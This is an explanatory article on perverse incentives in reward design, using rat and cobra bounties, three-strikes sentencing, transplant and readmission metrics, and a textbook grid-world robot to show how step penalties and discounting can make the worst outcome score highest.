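# Perverse incentives in reward design: how a penalised or time-limited objective can make an agent prefer the worst outcome

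## What a perverse incentive is and how an agent adds up its rewards

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty scheme in which the behaviour that earns the most reward works against the designers' aim. The term comes from economics, where the usual examples are bounties, subsidies and performance targets. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores for its actions. In the most severe cases, the outcome the designers most wanted to avoid earns the highest reward.

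Definitions of a perverse incentive differ in how much harm they require. *Perverse incentives* (2022), from South Australia's anti-corruption commission (ICAC), applies the term to any incentive with "unforeseen and unwelcome results". The United Nations Development Programme's 2021 glossary, reproduced in National Central University's *Perverse incentives*, has a stricter definition that requires the incentive to make the original problem worse or draw effort away from the places that need it most. A scheme that makes the problem worse does more damage the better people respond to it.

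### Rats, pigs and cobras

One example comes from Hanoi in 1902, when the city was under French rule. The historian Michael G. Vann pieced the episode together from colonial files, as he recounts in Gilbert (2018), *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Bubonic plague was spreading from southern China, and medical researchers had recently identified rats and their fleas as carriers. The new French sewers gave rats a home without predators, and residents of the French quarter reported rats climbing out of their toilets, as Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The authorities offered a bounty of about a penny for each rat's tail. They asked for only the tail because nobody at city hall wanted to receive thousands of carcasses.

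People handed in thousands of tails. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails on the outskirts of the city, then found that villagers there were farming rats. The farmers cut off the tails, collected the money and let the rats keep breeding. Smugglers also brought rats in from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

The scheme had two faults. First, a tail is good evidence of a dead rat only if nobody has a reason to cut tails off live ones. Second, the city paid for dead rats when it wanted fewer living ones, so a farmer could collect the bounty indefinitely by breeding rats and killing the surplus. Requiring the whole carcass would therefore not have closed the farms.

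All of this rests on the work of one historian, Vann, whose accounts vary a little. He gives the payment as a penny in one interview and a few cents in another, and the place of delivery as either city hall or a police station. More importantly, sources differ on whether the recorded kills came before or during the bounty. In a 2012 episode of the podcast Freakonomics, Vann read out daily kills of 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, which the programme credited to hired exterminators working before the bounty began. Franceschini dates the bounty to April, which would place the same kills during it. There is good evidence that people bred rats for the money. It is also plausible that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with, but the kill figures cannot show this because they cover only dead rats.

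A later case from the same podcast includes an estimate of the number of living animals. In 2007 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who monitored the scheme, estimated that there were about 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed more kills than that, yet the population had grown. Some of the tails probably came from elsewhere, since a local meat processor had taken calls from people asking for them. But a drought had also ended, and the post was handing out leftover canteen food as bait, which fattened the pigs that hunters missed. A bounty can therefore backfire for reasons that have little to do with what it pays for, so a rise in the pest population does not by itself prove a perverse incentive.

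The best-known story of a perverse incentive, about a bounty on cobras in Delhi, has little evidence behind it. In the usual version, which the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told on Freakonomics, a British official offered the bounty, residents farmed cobras to collect it, and the government cancelled the scheme. The farmers then released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the phrase "cobra effect" from the story in 2001. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, found little evidence that it happened. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, a 2025 investigation (since updated) by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution.

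The society did find a rumour that people bred snakes for rewards. The Madras government paid for more than 1.25 million snakes in a year and then, in May 1873, halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reporting the cut mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the reward, but gave a reason to doubt it: the country had so many wild snakes that there seemed no limit to the number people could catch. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society called breeding in confinement for the reward "highly improbable", and traced the rumour to people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched. The investigators have a cause to defend, and their records come from Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi, so they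 have not disproved the Delhi story. But that story is an anecdote, not evidence of how people respond to bounties. The Bombay officials of 1877 are perhaps a more instructive example than the Delhi story, since they considered the perverse response before they changed the reward.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The best-known statement of the general point is *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which the management scholar Steven Kerr first published in 1975. Kerr observes that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Hanoi, for example, rewarded people for rat tails in the hope of having fewer rats. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the related idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being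 a good measure.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that the mismatch is not always folly. Organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to get some of each. A police department, for instance, may depend in practice on a good deal of what is in effect social work. This objection does not justify the rat bounty, but it shows that we need to know how the designers themselves rank the possible outcomes, all things considered, before we can say that a scheme ranks them wrongly.

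### The sum that the agent makes large

We also need to know how the scheme ranks the outcomes, and reinforcement learning has precise terms for this. Suppose a courier has to carry a vase across town by bicycle. The courier is the *agent*, the one who chooses the actions. In other cases, the agent may be a hospital or a program. The employer most wants the vase to arrive whole, but would rather have it safe in the depot than broken.

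The employer scores the courier at each step, and a step is one minute. The rule that gives a number to each step is the *reward function*. Here it subtracts 1 point for every minute on the road, a *step cost* meant to discourage dawdling. It adds 20 points for handing over a whole vase and nothing for a broken one. The courier may also refuse the job at the depot, for 0 points.

An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end. Refusal and hand-over are *terminal states*, which end the episode, so no reward or penalty counts after them. There is also a *time limit*, because the employer closes the book after 30 minutes wherever the courier is. The time limit depends only on the clock, not on what has happened, but it also stops the score from changing. For example, if a customer rings to complain after the book has closed, the complaint doesn't lower the courier's score.

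The courier's rule for choosing an action in each situation (walk the bicycle over cobbles, say, or refuse vases on icy days) is a *policy*. The sum of the rewards over the whole episode is the *return*. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on up to the last step T, the return G is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a point counts the same in every minute. With γ = 0.9, a point in the second minute is worth 0.9 of a point in the first, and a point in the twelfth is worth only about 0.31. Designers often set γ a little below 1, partly because this keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end.

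A careful ride takes 12 minutes, so with γ = 1 its return is 20 − 12 = 8. When luck affects the result, the measure is the average return over many episodes. Training adjusts a program's policy over many episodes towards the choices that brought higher returns. The employer's feelings about vases affect training only as far as the reward function expresses them.

### Preference reversals, mild and severe

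A *preference reversal* is a pair of outcomes, A and B, where the reward function's designers rank A below B but A has the higher return. Suppose a reckless ride takes 6 minutes and breaks the vase. The returns under three versions of the employer's scheme are as follows.

| Outcome, from best to worst for the employer | Original rule, γ = 1 | Original rule, γ = 0.9 | Any hand-over earns 20, γ = 1 |
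|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vase delivered after 12 minutes | 8 | −0.9 | 8 |
| Job refused, vase safe in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken vase delivered after 6 minutes | −6 | −4.7 | 14 |

Under the original rule without discounting, the returns fall in the order the employer wants. Lowering γ to 0.9 changes that order. The 20 points arrive only in the twelfth minute, so they shrink to about 6.3, while the penalties for the road, most of which fall earlier, shrink from 12 to about 7.2. Delivery now has a negative return, so the courier does best to stay at home. The order changes when the discount factor drops below about 0.92, even though the rewards and penalties stay the same. This is the mild form of reversal, in which a mediocre outcome beats the good one but the worst outcome still comes last.

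In the last column, the employer no longer opens the boxes and gives 20 points for any hand-over. The broken vase now scores highest of the three outcomes. This is the severe form, in which the agent most prefers the outcome the designers consider worst. Without the per-minute penalty, a whole vase and a broken one would both earn 20 points, and the courier would gain nothing by riding recklessly. The penalty was meant to encourage speed, but it makes the broken vase score higher because reckless riding is faster. The severe form can also occur without a faulty measurement, since a time penalty can make a quick failure score higher than a slow success.

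The rat bounty has the same structure. Killing a rat earns one payment and ends the income from that rat. Cutting the tail off a female and keeping her earns the same payment now, plus the discounted payments for her young. If those later payments exceed the discounted cost of feeding the rats, G is larger for breeding than for killing, so the bounty encourages people to breed the animals it was meant to eliminate.

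The definition does not depend on how far one return exceeds another. An agent that reliably maximises its return will refuse the vase to gain 0.9 of a point just as it would to gain 900. Real agents are less reliable, because people may also care about the vase or their reputation, and a program may never come across the higher-return option during training. A preference reversal is therefore a property of the reward function, and finding out whether a given agent acts on it requires evidence about that agent.

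This matters when deciding what to repair. Suppose the courier refuses every job. Under the original rule with γ = 1, this is a failure to learn. Perhaps the courier's first few rides all ended in broken vases at −6 points each, so refusing for 0 looked better. But a return of 8 was available, and the courier would find it with more practice or better instruction. Under the same rule with γ = 0.9, the courier who refuses every job has learned well. No policy in the table earns more than 0, so a better learner would only settle on refusal sooner.

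The behaviour is identical in the two cases, but one can tell them apart by comparing the agent's return with that of an example of what the designers wanted, if one can score such an example. If the agent's return is lower, the agent has not yet found the behaviour that the reward function favours, and further training may help. If the agent's return is higher, the objective is at fault, and further training tends to entrench the bad behaviour. Both faults can occur together. Under the rule that rewards any hand-over, a clumsy courier who breaks vases on a slow, careful ride earns 8 of the 14 points available, and with practice will learn to ride faster while still breaking them.

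## Prison sentences and hospital survival targets

A legislature that raises the sentence for one crime can give offenders a reason to commit a worse one. A regulator that counts the patients alive on a fixed day gives a hospital a reason to keep a patient alive until that day, even if the patient would not have wanted it. Both incentives are perverse in principle, but it is harder to show that anyone has acted on them. The evidence ranges from recordings of doctors giving their reasons to national death statistics that researchers interpret in opposite ways.

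### Marginal deterrence

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from committing the more harmful one when it benefits them more. The economist George Stigler developed this argument in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). *Marginal deterrence* is the extra punishment a person risks by committing the worse of two crimes. If a court would execute someone for a minor assault, it can't punish murder more severely.

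Suppose a robber meets a witness who can identify him. His chance of conviction is 60% if the witness lives and 40% if he kills the witness. Robbery carries 5 years in prison and murder carries 30. His expected sentence is 0.6 × 5 = 3 years if he spares the witness and 0.4 × 30 = 12 years if he kills. If the legislature raises the sentence for repeat robbers like him to 25 years, his expected sentence for sparing the witness rises to 0.6 × 25 = 15 years, while the expected sentence for killing stays at 12.

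In general, killing is the cheaper choice when

(chance of conviction if the witness dies) ÷ (chance if the witness lives) < (sentence for robbery) ÷ (sentence for murder)

Under the old law the right-hand side is 5/30, so killing would have to reduce the robber's chance of conviction from 60% to below 10%. Under the new law the right-hand side is 25/30, so reducing the chance to below 50% is enough.

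The legislature hopes that the robber will stay at home, but whether he does depends on what the robbery is worth to him. Suppose he values the proceeds as highly as 13 years of freedom. His average returns, in years, are then as follows.

| What the robber does, from best to worst for the legislature | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Robs and spares the witness | 13 − 3 = 10 | 13 − 15 = −2 |
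| Robs and kills the witness | 13 − 12 = 1 | 13 − 12 = 1 |

The new law gives the worst outcome the highest return, which is the severe form of preference reversal. Few robberies are worth 13 years to anyone, however. If the proceeds are worth only 4, both kinds of robbery have a negative return (−11 and −8), and the robber does best to stay at home, as the legislature intended. But the worse kind still has the higher return of the two. This matters when a robber expects an empty shop and finds someone in it, because he can no longer choose to stay at home.

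Discounting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 5 years in prison count as about 4.1, 25 years as 9.3 and 30 years as 9.6. The 20 years that the legislature added to the robbery sentence count as only about 5, so they deter fewer robberies than their length suggests. The discounted sentence for murder is hardly longer than the one for robbery, so the robber is better off killing the witness if that lowers his chance of conviction by little more than 3%.

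This argument assumes that killing the witness makes conviction less likely. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1992 that it may make conviction more likely, because the police work harder on murders. US police cleared 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of reported robberies. If killing the witness raised the robber's chance of conviction to 70%, his expected sentence would be 21 years instead of 15, and he would be better off sparing the witness even under the new law. The robber therefore has an incentive to kill only when the witness provides most of the evidence against him.

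### Three-strikes laws and homicide

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed "three strikes and you're out" laws. Most required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, on a third conviction for a serious violent crime. That sentence is close to the one for murder, so Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, asked whether the laws increased homicides.

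Homicides were falling almost everywhere, but more slowly in the states with the new laws. Marvell and Moody found that homicides in those states fell 11.5% from the two years before the laws to the two years after. In the other 26 states they fell 19.0% or 25.7%, depending on the years compared. Marvell and Moody then ran a regression on all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for age structure, employment, income, poverty and the prison population. The laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run, or about 1,400 additional deaths a year at first and 3,300 later.

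Few robbers would ever make this calculation, but Marvell and Moody show that very few are enough to produce an effect of that size. The United States has about 6 murders for every 1,000 other violent crimes. If the law turns one in a thousand of those crimes into a killing, the number of murders rises by about a sixth.

Two of their checks support the explanation. The law gives offenders no similar reason to commit more of the other crimes, and these differed by at most 2% between the two groups of states. When they estimated the effect separately for each state, 23 of the 24 estimates were positive.

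Other results in the same paper are harder to reconcile with it. In the three years before the laws, homicide was already growing about 4–5% a year faster in the states that would pass them than in other states, compared with 9–10% faster in the year of the law and the year after. The earlier differences are small enough to be chance, but they are all in the same direction. Homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998 in New York, which had no such law, and leaving out that state reduces the short-run estimate to 7–8%.

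California fits the explanation least well. Its law was the strictest, since any felony could count as the third strike, yet one method estimates 3% more homicides there and the other 3% fewer, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Marvell and Moody attribute most of the variation between states to chance. Courts in most of the other states sentenced very few people under the laws. Marvell and Moody respond that criminals may have feared the laws mistakenly, which is possible but makes the explanation difficult to test.

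*Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy* (Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, 2002) repeated the analysis with cities instead of states. According to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*, it compared 188 cities and found homicide 13–14% higher in the short term and 16–24% higher in the long term where a three-strikes law applied. This adds less support than a fully independent study would, because the cities lie in the same states and the laws took effect in the same years. Anything else that slowed the fall in homicide there would bias both studies. Homicide totals also don't show how many victims were witnesses. The link between the laws and slower falls in homicide is fairly well established, but the claim that robbers were killing to avoid a third strike is mainly inferred from the incentive.

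### Three-strikes offenders in California

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, took a more direct approach, using the criminal records of individual offenders in California. Because any felony could count as a third strike under the state's law, an offender with two strikes faced much the same sentence for a theft as for an armed robbery. Iyengar estimated that the law reduced participation in crime by 20% among offenders facing a second strike and by 28% among those facing a third. However, the probability that third-strike offenders committed violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points.

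Marginal deterrence predicts both results. The higher penalty deters some people from offending, and the flat scale gives the rest no reason to prefer the milder crime. But part of the rise in the violent share of crimes could come from the deterrence itself. Suppose that offenders would have committed 100 crimes without the law, 30 of them violent, and that the law prevents 28 thefts and no other crimes. Violent crimes then make up 30 of the remaining 72, or 42% instead of 30%, although nobody has become more violent. To find out whether the law led thieves to commit robberies instead, one needs the number of violent crimes as well as their share.

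Individual records are better evidence than state totals because they identify the people who faced the penalty. But they do not support the homicide estimate, since Iyengar measured violent crime in general, in the state where Marvell and Moody found no clear change in homicides.

### A heart transplant and the 365th day

We know much more about the motive in the next case because someone recorded the meetings. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published the story in October 2019. Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran, had received a new heart at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up.

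The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, judged transplant programmes largely by the proportion of patients alive one year after surgery. Newark Beth Israel had transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six recipients had died within a year, a survival rate of 84.2%. If Young died too, the rate would fall to 81.6%. The national rate was about 91.5%. A programme that fell too far below its expected rate risked an audit and, at worst, losing its Medicare funding. More than 20 programmes had lost that funding in the previous decade, and most had closed.

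As a reward function, the measure gives one point for each patient alive on day 365 and nothing for a patient who died earlier. It counts a death on day 364 but not one on day 366. A patient on a ventilator who will never wake earns the same point as one who has gone back to work.

When a cardiologist asked about Young at a meeting in April 2019, Mark Zucker, the director of the programme, replied, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." That was the date of the next national report on survival rates. Zucker also cautioned the staff against offering the family palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of prolonging life, until September, when the year would be up. At a meeting in May he called the plan unethical but practical, because "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". He believed that the measure had set the interests of one patient against those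 of everyone still waiting for a heart, and his argument has some merit.

The hospital also kept another heart recipient, Yosry Awad, for several days without a medical reason, according to three people familiar with his care. His record listed the first anniversary of his transplant as the date to wait for. On one recording, a surgeon recalled a lung recipient who stayed until day 366, moved to a rehabilitation centre and died there the same day. Hospitals normally want to free up these beds, and an intensive-care bed can cost more than $3,000 a day, but according to Zucker, the administration agreed to house Young indefinitely.

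It is unclear whether Young's family would have ranked this outcome last. Nobody at the hospital asked them about his future care until late July, ten months after the operation. His sister Andrea, who had the legal authority to decide for him, later told ProPublica that she was not ready to have the ventilator removed, although she was considering an order against resuscitation. She might have chosen much the same treatment. The recordings show more clearly that the team kept the choice from her to prevent a decision that would lower the survival rate.

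CMS inspected the hospital and reported in December 2019 that the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious category. According to ProPublica's account of the findings, the hospital had repeatedly failed to carry out its own recommendations after operations went wrong, and three patients had suffered brain damage within seven months, apparently from similar causes. Doctors had also noted a poor outlook for a patient whose details match Young's, but the inspectors found no evidence that they had told his next of kin. These findings concern safety and disclosure, while the link with the survival rate comes from the recordings and from staff who spoke to ProPublica.

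The hospital objected to some of the findings and to the "immediate jeopardy" label, but took corrective measures. It had already complained that ProPublica took remarks from long medical discussions out of context. A year later, its outside lawyers, advised by transplant experts, concluded that Young's care "was not affected or compromised by concerns about survival rates", ProPublica reported when Zucker left the hospital. The hospital commissioned that review, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the director's words. The lawyers may still be right that Young would have received the same drugs and ventilator whatever measure the hospital was judged by. He died in September 2022, and his sister later sued the hospital, ProPublica reported.

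There is strong evidence that the measure influenced decisions at this hospital, but little sign that hospitals generally behave this way. If they did, deaths would dip before day 365 and jump afterwards. Nationally, deaths among heart and liver recipients do neither. Lung recipients have about a third higher risk of death in the 30 days after day 365 than before it. That is consistent with hospitals behaving this way but doesn't prove it, because deaths don't dip beforehand.

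Surgeons are similarly judged by how many of their patients die within 30 days of surgery. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* covers 1.7 million patients at 158 hospitals and reports no jump in deaths on days 31–35 at any of them. Such tests would miss a hospital that prolonged treatment for only a handful of patients, as Newark Beth Israel is said to have done.

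### How regulators changed the survival measure

CMS had already decided to drop the requirement that programmes submit survival data to renew their Medicare approval. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons welcomed the decision in *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019), published a few days before the Newark story. The agency was responding to a different side effect. Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, quoted it as saying that programmes were potentially avoiding certain patients and that many organs were going unused. The easiest way for a programme to protect its survival rate is to refuse risky transplants, because a refusal isn't recorded as a death after surgery.

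The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplant programmes, kept its own reviews but changed what they measure. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring* describes four measures that replaced one-year survival. Two have been in use since July 2022. One counts transplanted organs that fail in the first 90 days, and the other counts failures between day 90 and day 365 among organs that lasted the first 90. Both treat a patient's death as a failure. The other two, added in 2023 and 2024, track how often a programme accepts the organs it is offered and how many of its patients die before they receive a transplant.

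The last two give programmes a reason not to turn away difficult cases. So does risk adjustment, because the network compares each programme's results with those expected for similar patients and organs. For example, a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped carries about a 60% higher risk of failure, and the expected figure allows for that. None of this helps a patient in Young's position, because the expected figure is fixed once the operation is over, and a death on day 364 still counts while one on day 366 does not. The network has also added a deadline at day 90.

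The network has since made both deadlines matter less. Until March 2025 it reviewed an adult programme if the programme's failure rate was probably more than 1.75 times the expected rate. OPTN's *Update Criteria for Post-Transplant Graft Survival Metrics* (2024) raised that figure to 2.25 to encourage more transplants with complex organs and patients. Fewer programmes are now close enough to the threshold for one death to trigger a review, but the network will also identify fewer programmes that are doing badly. The committee responsible had refused to suspend the reviews altogether.

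### Penalties for readmission within 30 days

Medicare applies the same kind of deadline to patients who leave hospital. It cuts payments by up to 3% for hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days of discharge. The government announced this Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in April 2010 and began the penalties in October 2012. It wanted hospitals to prepare patients better for going home and to check on them afterwards.

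If a patient with heart failure gets worse 20 days after discharge, readmitting her moves the hospital closer to a penalty. Treating her in the emergency department and sending her home does not, and neither does her dying at home. On this measure alone, a death without treatment scores better than a readmission that saves her life.

Several studies found more deaths among heart-failure patients after the programme began. UCLA Health's *Federal policy to reduce re-hospitalizations is linked to increased mortality rates* describes one in which researchers at UCLA and Harvard followed 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals. Readmissions fell and deaths rose, both within 30 days of discharge and within a year.

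Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied a much larger group of 8.3 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack or pneumonia between 2005 and 2015. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the death rate within 30 days of discharge for heart failure rose by 0.49 percentage points after the programme was announced and by a further 0.52 once the penalties were in force. The death rate for pneumonia also rose. The rate for heart attack did not change significantly, although the same penalty applied to that condition.

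Other studies found no harm. In a 2017 JAMA study, also reported by Healthcare Dive, lower readmission rates were not associated with more deaths after discharge and may have been associated with fewer. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, studied the same three conditions as Wadhera and colleagues. They found no increase in deaths, in hospital or after discharge, associated with the program's announcement or its penalties.

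Much of the disagreement is about the trend before 2010. In the Wadhera data, deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the announcement. Subtracting that from the later increases leaves 0.22 and 0.25 points, or roughly one additional death for every 400 to 450 discharges. Wadhera and colleagues tentatively attribute this remainder to the programme. Khera and colleagues examined whether the rise became steeper at either date and concluded that it did not. With an effect this small, the answer depends heavily on how one extends the earlier trend.

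The result also depends on when the count begins. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant association when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days after discharge. One possible reason is that more dying patients were leaving hospital to spend their last days at home or in a hospice. This would move their deaths from the in-hospital count to the post-discharge count without changing the total. Hospitals may also have begun to treat milder cases without admitting them, which would make the admitted patients a sicker group.

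No comparison between hospitals fully solves this problem. The penalties took effect across most of the country at once, so researchers have no good group of unaffected American hospitals. They can use national data to compare hospitals that cut readmissions sharply with those that did not, but a well-run hospital may reduce both readmissions and deaths for the same reasons.

The causal evidence is therefore weaker here than in the Newark case, where the people responsible explained what they were doing. The most suggestive detail in the Wadhera data is that the increase in deaths was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. Hospitals could have produced that pattern by turning away sick patients to avoid the penalty or by sending dying patients home at their own request. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many of those patients came back for help and were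 refused a bed.

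## A grid-world robot that walks into the losing square

In a simulated world with only a few squares, anyone can change the penalty and recompute the best behaviour exactly, whereas hospital records cannot show how the same patients would have fared under a different penalty. The standard example of such a world is a small grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. As the penalty for each step rises, the robot's best policy changes from avoiding all risk to taking short cuts, and finally to walking into the square that counts as a loss.

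### The grid without slips

The grid has four columns and three rows.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | above | exit, +1 |
| | wall | beside | exit, −1 |
| start | | below | corner |

The robot moves one square at a time, and the run ends when it reaches either exit. Each move carries a penalty, c, which the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* initially sets at 0.04.

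Suppose first that every move works as intended. A robot in the corner can reach the −1 exit in one move, for a return of −1 − c. The +1 exit is four moves away (left, up, up, right), for a return of 1 − 4c. The bad exit wins when 3c is more than 2, so when the step cost exceeds 0.67. In general, if the bad exit is one move away and the good exit is n moves away, the bad one wins when

c > 2 ÷ (n − 1)

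The 2 is the difference in reward between the exits, and n − 1 is the number of steps saved by quitting. From the start, the losing exit is four moves away and the winning exit is five, so quitting saves only one step, and the step penalty would have to exceed 2 for the robot to prefer it.

Whether this is a perverse incentive depends on what the step penalty represents. If each step costs the owner 0.70 in fuel, a robot that leaves the corner by the nearest exit saves its owner money. But designers usually choose a step penalty just to make the robot hurry and would still prefer a slow success to a quick failure, in which case the robot's choice reverses their preference.

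### The best policy when moves can slip

In the textbook's version, the robot moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and slips to the left or right of it 10% of the time each. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. A fixed list of five moves from the start to the +1 exit now works only about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. The robot therefore needs a policy that gives a move for every square where it might end up.

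An exercise in AIMA-exercises' *AIMA Artificial Intelligence a modern approch*, an open collection of the textbook's problems, asks for every step reward at which the best policy changes. Its hint is that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward. For this grid, without discounting, the average return of a policy is

(chance of ending on +1) − (chance of ending on −1) − c × (average number of steps)

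Two policies therefore tie when the step cost equals the prize given up divided by the steps saved. From the same corner, a robot that heads for the +1 exit gets there 77% of the time, and its run lasts 4.5 steps on average. A robot that heads straight up into the −1 exit still ends on +1 about 9% of the time, because it sometimes slips away and takes the other route, and its run lasts 1.5 steps on average. Heading for the −1 exit gives up 1.36 points of prize and saves 3.0 steps, so it is the better policy when the step cost exceeds 0.45. Slips lower this threshold from 0.67 because they make the long route slower and less certain.

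Repeating this for every square gives the best policy at each step cost. The table follows a robot from the start.

| Step cost | Best route from the start | Chance of ending on −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.027 | Up the left side and along the top, taking no risks | 0% |
| 0.027 to 0.085 | The same, but heading for +1 if it slips down beside the −1 exit | 1.4% |
| 0.085 to 0.73 | The same, with a short cut past the −1 exit if it slips onto the bottom row | 3–4% |
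| 0.73 to 1.56 | Along the bottom and up past the −1 exit to +1 | 19% |
| 1.56 to 1.65 | Along the bottom to the corner, then up into −1 | 79% |
| Above 1.65 | The same, and into −1 from the square beside it as well | 89% |

The step penalty is the same for both exits, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the robot's chance of ending on −1 from 19% to 79%. The two policies have almost the same average return at this point, so a designer watching only that number would see no sudden drop.

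When the penalty per step is smallest, the robot is very cautious. In the square beside the −1 exit, it pushes against the wall opposite the exit, because a slip can then only move it up or down. It may hit the wall many times before it slips.

Without discounting, any positive step reward makes the robot stay forever, because it can collect an unlimited return by avoiding both exits. A discount factor below 1 makes that return finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.005 per step is worth at most 0.5 in total, so the robot does better by going to the +1 exit.

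The grid therefore shows two opposite biases that a reward function can have. Whatever the result, *termination bias* pushes the agent to end the episode early, and *survival bias* pushes it to prolong the episode. Adding a constant to every step's reward can turn one into the other.

The same move can be a mistake under one reward function and the best choice under another, as with the courier who refuses every job. In *MDP*, Hahsler simulated a hand-written policy that sends the robot up wherever it can, including from the corner. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the policy's average return from the corner was −0.87, although 0.43 was possible. With a penalty of 0.50 per step, going up from the corner would have been the best move.

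### Checking the printed threshold

The textbook's third edition gives −1.6284 as the step reward below which the robot heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. Gao's lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021), repeat the figure. The table above instead puts the last policy change at a step penalty of 1.65, and the value equations confirm this.

The value of a square, U, is the average return from that square onwards under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

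U(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward for being in square s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the robot from s to s′. The sum covers every square where the robot might land, and the maximum picks the best action. In the square beside the −1 exit, with step reward r and no discounting, the two moves in question have these values:

Up: r + 0.8 × U(above) + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × U(beside)

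Right: r + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × U(above) + 0.1 × U(below)

At r = −1.6284, solving these equations together with those for the other squares gives a value of −3.039 for going up and −3.059 for going right, so going up, towards the +1 exit, is still slightly better. The two moves tie at r = −1.6497, with both worth −3.088.

The shorter method gives the same answer. From this square, a robot that goes up reaches +1 in 88% of runs and takes 2.33 steps on average, while one that goes right reaches it in 9% of runs and takes 1.38 steps. Going right loses 1.57 points on average and saves 0.95 of a step, so it loses 1.57 / 0.95 = 1.65 points for each step saved.

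Gao draws this square's arrow towards the +1 exit for all step rewards below −1.6284, and explains that this exit is better on average even though the −1 exit is closer. That is true only for step rewards between −1.6497 and −1.6284. Below −1.6497, the arrow should point into the −1 exit.

The third edition also gives the wrong lower limit for the range in which the robot takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of falling into −1. The printed value is −0.4278, but the policy Gao draws for that range doesn't change until −0.4526, when the corner robot starts to quit. The other printed limits, −0.0850 and −0.0221, are right. The textbook draws four best policies for different ranges and mentions six others, which matches the ten the equations give.

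Different ways of counting the rewards cannot explain the discrepancy. Hahsler's version applies no step penalty to the move into an exit, whereas the third edition penalises every move. Omitting that penalty raises the value of every square by the same 0.04, so it changes none of the robot's choices. The errors make little difference to the robot's return, but they show that it is worth recomputing even a textbook's thresholds before relying on them.

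### When quitting beats carrying on

The thresholds above assume a robot that knows the whole grid. A program that is still learning may have no idea how to reach the good exit, so it compares quitting with carrying on and failing. Suppose that quitting costs a penalty K, and that T steps remain before the time limit. Carrying on without success costs c at each of those steps, so quitting is better when

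K < cT

With discounting and no time limit, the cost of carrying on is c + γc + γ²c and so on, which adds up to c ÷ (1 − γ). Quitting is then better when

K < c ÷ (1 − γ)

With both discounting and a time limit, the cost is c(1 − γ^T) ÷ (1 − γ).

In this grid, K = 1 and c = 0.04. Without discounting, a robot that can't find the good exit should quit if more than 25 steps remain. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the discounted step penalties for wandering forever total 4, so the robot should still quit and take the penalty of 1. With γ = 0.95 they total only 0.8, so it should keep wandering. A lower discount factor therefore weakens termination bias, but it also shrinks the reward for a distant success.

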